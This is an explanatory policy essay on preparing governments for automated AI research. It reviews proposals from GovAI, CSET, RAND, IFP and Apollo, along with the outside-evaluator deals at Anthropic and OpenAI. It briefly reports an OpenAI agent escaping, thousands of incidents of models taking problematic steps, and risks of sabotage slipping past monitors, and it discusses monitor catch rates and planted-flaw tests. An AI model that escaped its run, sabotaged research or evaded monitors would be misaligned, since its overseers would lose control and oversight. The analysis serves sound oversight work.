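Axios' September 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column contrasts an ordinary manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI to search and to improve emails and doesn't understand the hype, while the data scientist works with it all day and sees it beat optimistic forecasts. AI companies also have new models weeks before the public does, so their staff often warn about progress that outsiders can't check. Officials who use AI mainly as an office tool are in much the same position as the manager.

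Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI R&D inside companies or don't specify what to report. Journalists have uncovered some of the information these rules miss. Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to Bradley Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026). Most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.

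Officials who took the subject seriously also risked ridicule. In early 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* warned that anyone who mentioned recursive self-improvement in Washington or Westminster would probably meet "chuckles and Skynet jokes", after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The mood in Washington changed within months. In September, after the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, even Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Ridicule may now be a smaller obstacle than the loss of money and attention once news coverage fades.

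### Funding after outbreaks

Attention to a risk can fade quickly, as it has with pandemic preparedness. A World Bank working group called its 2017 report on the subject *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States started a programme to prepare hospitals for emergencies. Its budget reached $515 million in 2004 but had fallen to about $276 million by 2020, when Covid-19 arrived.

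Emergency money can also come late. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, and in the meantime the administration diverted $589 million, mostly from funds for Ebola. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it more than triples during a delay that long. Even after Covid-19, when the White House requested $88.2 billion over five years in 2022 to prepare for future pandemics, Congress did not provide it.

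US federal agencies start planning their budgets well over a year before the financial year begins on October 1. An official who became convinced in December 2026 that AI research would soon be automated could expect new money from the ordinary budget in October 2027 at the earliest. The official would then have at most five months to hire people before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

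The comparison with preparing for epidemics has limits. Public interest in AI may last longer, because outbreaks end while AI keeps spreading and affecting jobs and electricity bills. A falling budget isn't always a sign of neglect, since a government doesn't have to buy the same stockpile every year. But AI is harder to prepare for in some ways. Health agencies have studied many epidemics, but nobody has experienced an intelligence explosion, and private companies hold most of the evidence about whether one is starting.

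### The GovAI paper

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for a crisis to act. The think tank GovAI published their paper with a Cambridge research group in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. It is unusual for senior people at these companies to ask governments to inspect them, though their involvement may also have softened the recommendations.

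The paper focuses on better software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips take years. Whether progress then accelerates depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast discoveries become harder to make. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if it is 1, and slows if it is lower. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty.

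Suppose *r* is 1.5 and AI does all the research. In the first four months, the company's software becomes twice as efficient, so it can run twice as many AI researchers and get twice as much research done. Each further doubling would then take about 21% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. If *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before.

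A law that took two years to pass would arrive too late in the fast case. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. They call the evidence preliminary. For example, limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

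Governments' first priority is to see what is happening inside AI companies. They should consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation, progress and oversight, and to have outsiders evaluate models before using them internally.

They also want governments to develop ways to slow or redirect automated research, such as conditions that companies must meet before continuing, tools for verifying international agreements, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. The remaining recommendations would help society adapt through emergency plans, safe use of AI in government, and safeguards against officials or companies using AI to seize power.

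Most of these are options to consider, without thresholds or dates. That makes them easier for 22 people to sign, but it leaves governments with the hard task of deciding how much evidence would justify slowing a company down.

### Evidence that might settle the disagreement

More data may not make that decision easy. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts who disagreed about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they imagined the process differently. The table lists the four possibilities the paper describes, and the last column is an inference about what evidence would favour each.

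| Model | What happens | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI overcomes each obstacle, and progress keeps accelerating | The pace keeps rising as people do less |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the research, but the gains are too small to sustain themselves | Automation rises while progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | The same tasks stay with people and take up more of the total time |
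| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers take on tasks that didn't exist before |

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is compatible with the early stages of all four. People on each side can also explain away results that don't fit their view. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a lack of general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools.

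Toner and colleagues still think better data would help. They divide possible benchmarks into four levels, which run from engineering up through experiments and ideas to research strategy. Evidence from the top level may not appear until shortly before full automation, so they suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through the lower ones. The measures they rate as both valuable and feasible include the pace of AI research and researchers' impressions of it.

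CSET's participants were more divided than Chan and colleagues over whether to make disclosure compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and feared that legal requirements would give company lawyers more control over the process. CSET's report suggests a compromise in which governments receive sensitive details and the public gets a general account.

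Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026) start from the same uncertainty in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, and look for policies that would work well whichever course AI development takes. They point out that companies don't systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, which matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They also treat research agents as an existing security problem. An agent with access to a company's most sensitive code and models could, if someone compromised it, subtly influence later systems. Protecting against this is worthwhile even if progress soon slows.

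The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, offers a more detailed programme along these lines. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) answers the employees' statement with 23 "low-regret" recommendations. One is for Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Expert staff hired with that money would be useful however soon transformative AI arrives. "Low-regret" is harder to defend for the recommendation to gather more intelligence on foreign AI development, because other countries might respond by becoming more secretive.

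### Apollo's reporting standard

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose specific figures for companies to report to the US government. They concentrate on whether people still check AI's work and make the main decisions, and avoid measures such as AI's share of new code, which is already close to its maximum.

| What the company would report | What a government would learn |
|---|---|
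| Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people | Whether anyone would notice sabotage |
| Time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix | Whether people can stop an incident in time, and whether a surge of alerts is overwhelming them |
| Automation level for each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every step | Whether some research already runs almost without people |
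| Computing power and other resources that agents can use without approval | How much an agent could do with a bad idea or a hidden aim |
| Decisions that only people may make | Where the company has promised to keep control |
| Share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject | Whether human approval is more than a formality |
| Any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people | Whether the limits hold in practice |

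Some industries already use planted tests. American airport security shows screeners images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the organisation testing them already knows.

The test for planted flaws would need careful wording. Pistillo and colleagues would count flaws that neither monitors nor people identify, but a person can also dismiss a correct alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Suppose monitors catch 80% of planted flaws and people act on 70% of those alerts. If people find no flaws by themselves, 44% get through, because monitors miss 20% and people dismiss the alerts for another 24%. A company that published only the 20% figure would look much safer than it was.

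Reporting all three delays matters for a similar reason. When an OpenAI agent escaped in September, the company noticed quickly, and almost all of the delay was in stopping the run. Two bills introduced in Congress in July would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI, and figures on these delays could help them decide when to use them.

A company might do well on tests it knows are coming, so Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to check the reports. Apollo does such checks and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but they are needed no matter who does them. California's Government Operations Agency has separately recommended making it compulsory to report automation levels.

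### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have begun giving outside groups access without waiting for a law to require it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and the two sources listed below it.

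| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
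| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms give OpenAI too much control. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics agree. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff worry about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can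 ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes conversations with employees less useful for exposing something the company would rather not confirm.

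Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

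Assessors with access may still be unable to understand what they find. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An outside check can therefore have the same problem as the company's own review.

### Secrecy, premature rules and capture

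Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that figures on training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Outsiders can reduce this risk by working on a company's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. A government could also ask for results, such as the share of planted flaws that people missed, without collecting the code.

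Rules written too early could require companies to report the wrong things for years. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, suggests an approach called "radical optionality". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, summarises it as investing now in tools that governments might need in a future crisis. Governments could build expertise and legal powers without yet deciding how to regulate AI. This addresses much of the worry about premature rules, but governments could abuse those powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

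Capture is harder to prevent, because companies currently choose who examines them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Their combined average of at least $400 million a year is nearly five times what IFP wants for the government's testing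 centre, so private evaluators could end up with far more expertise than the officials who rely on them.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. METR and Apollo can't force an AI company to fix anything, so a government that relies on their reports still has to decide who can order a company to act.
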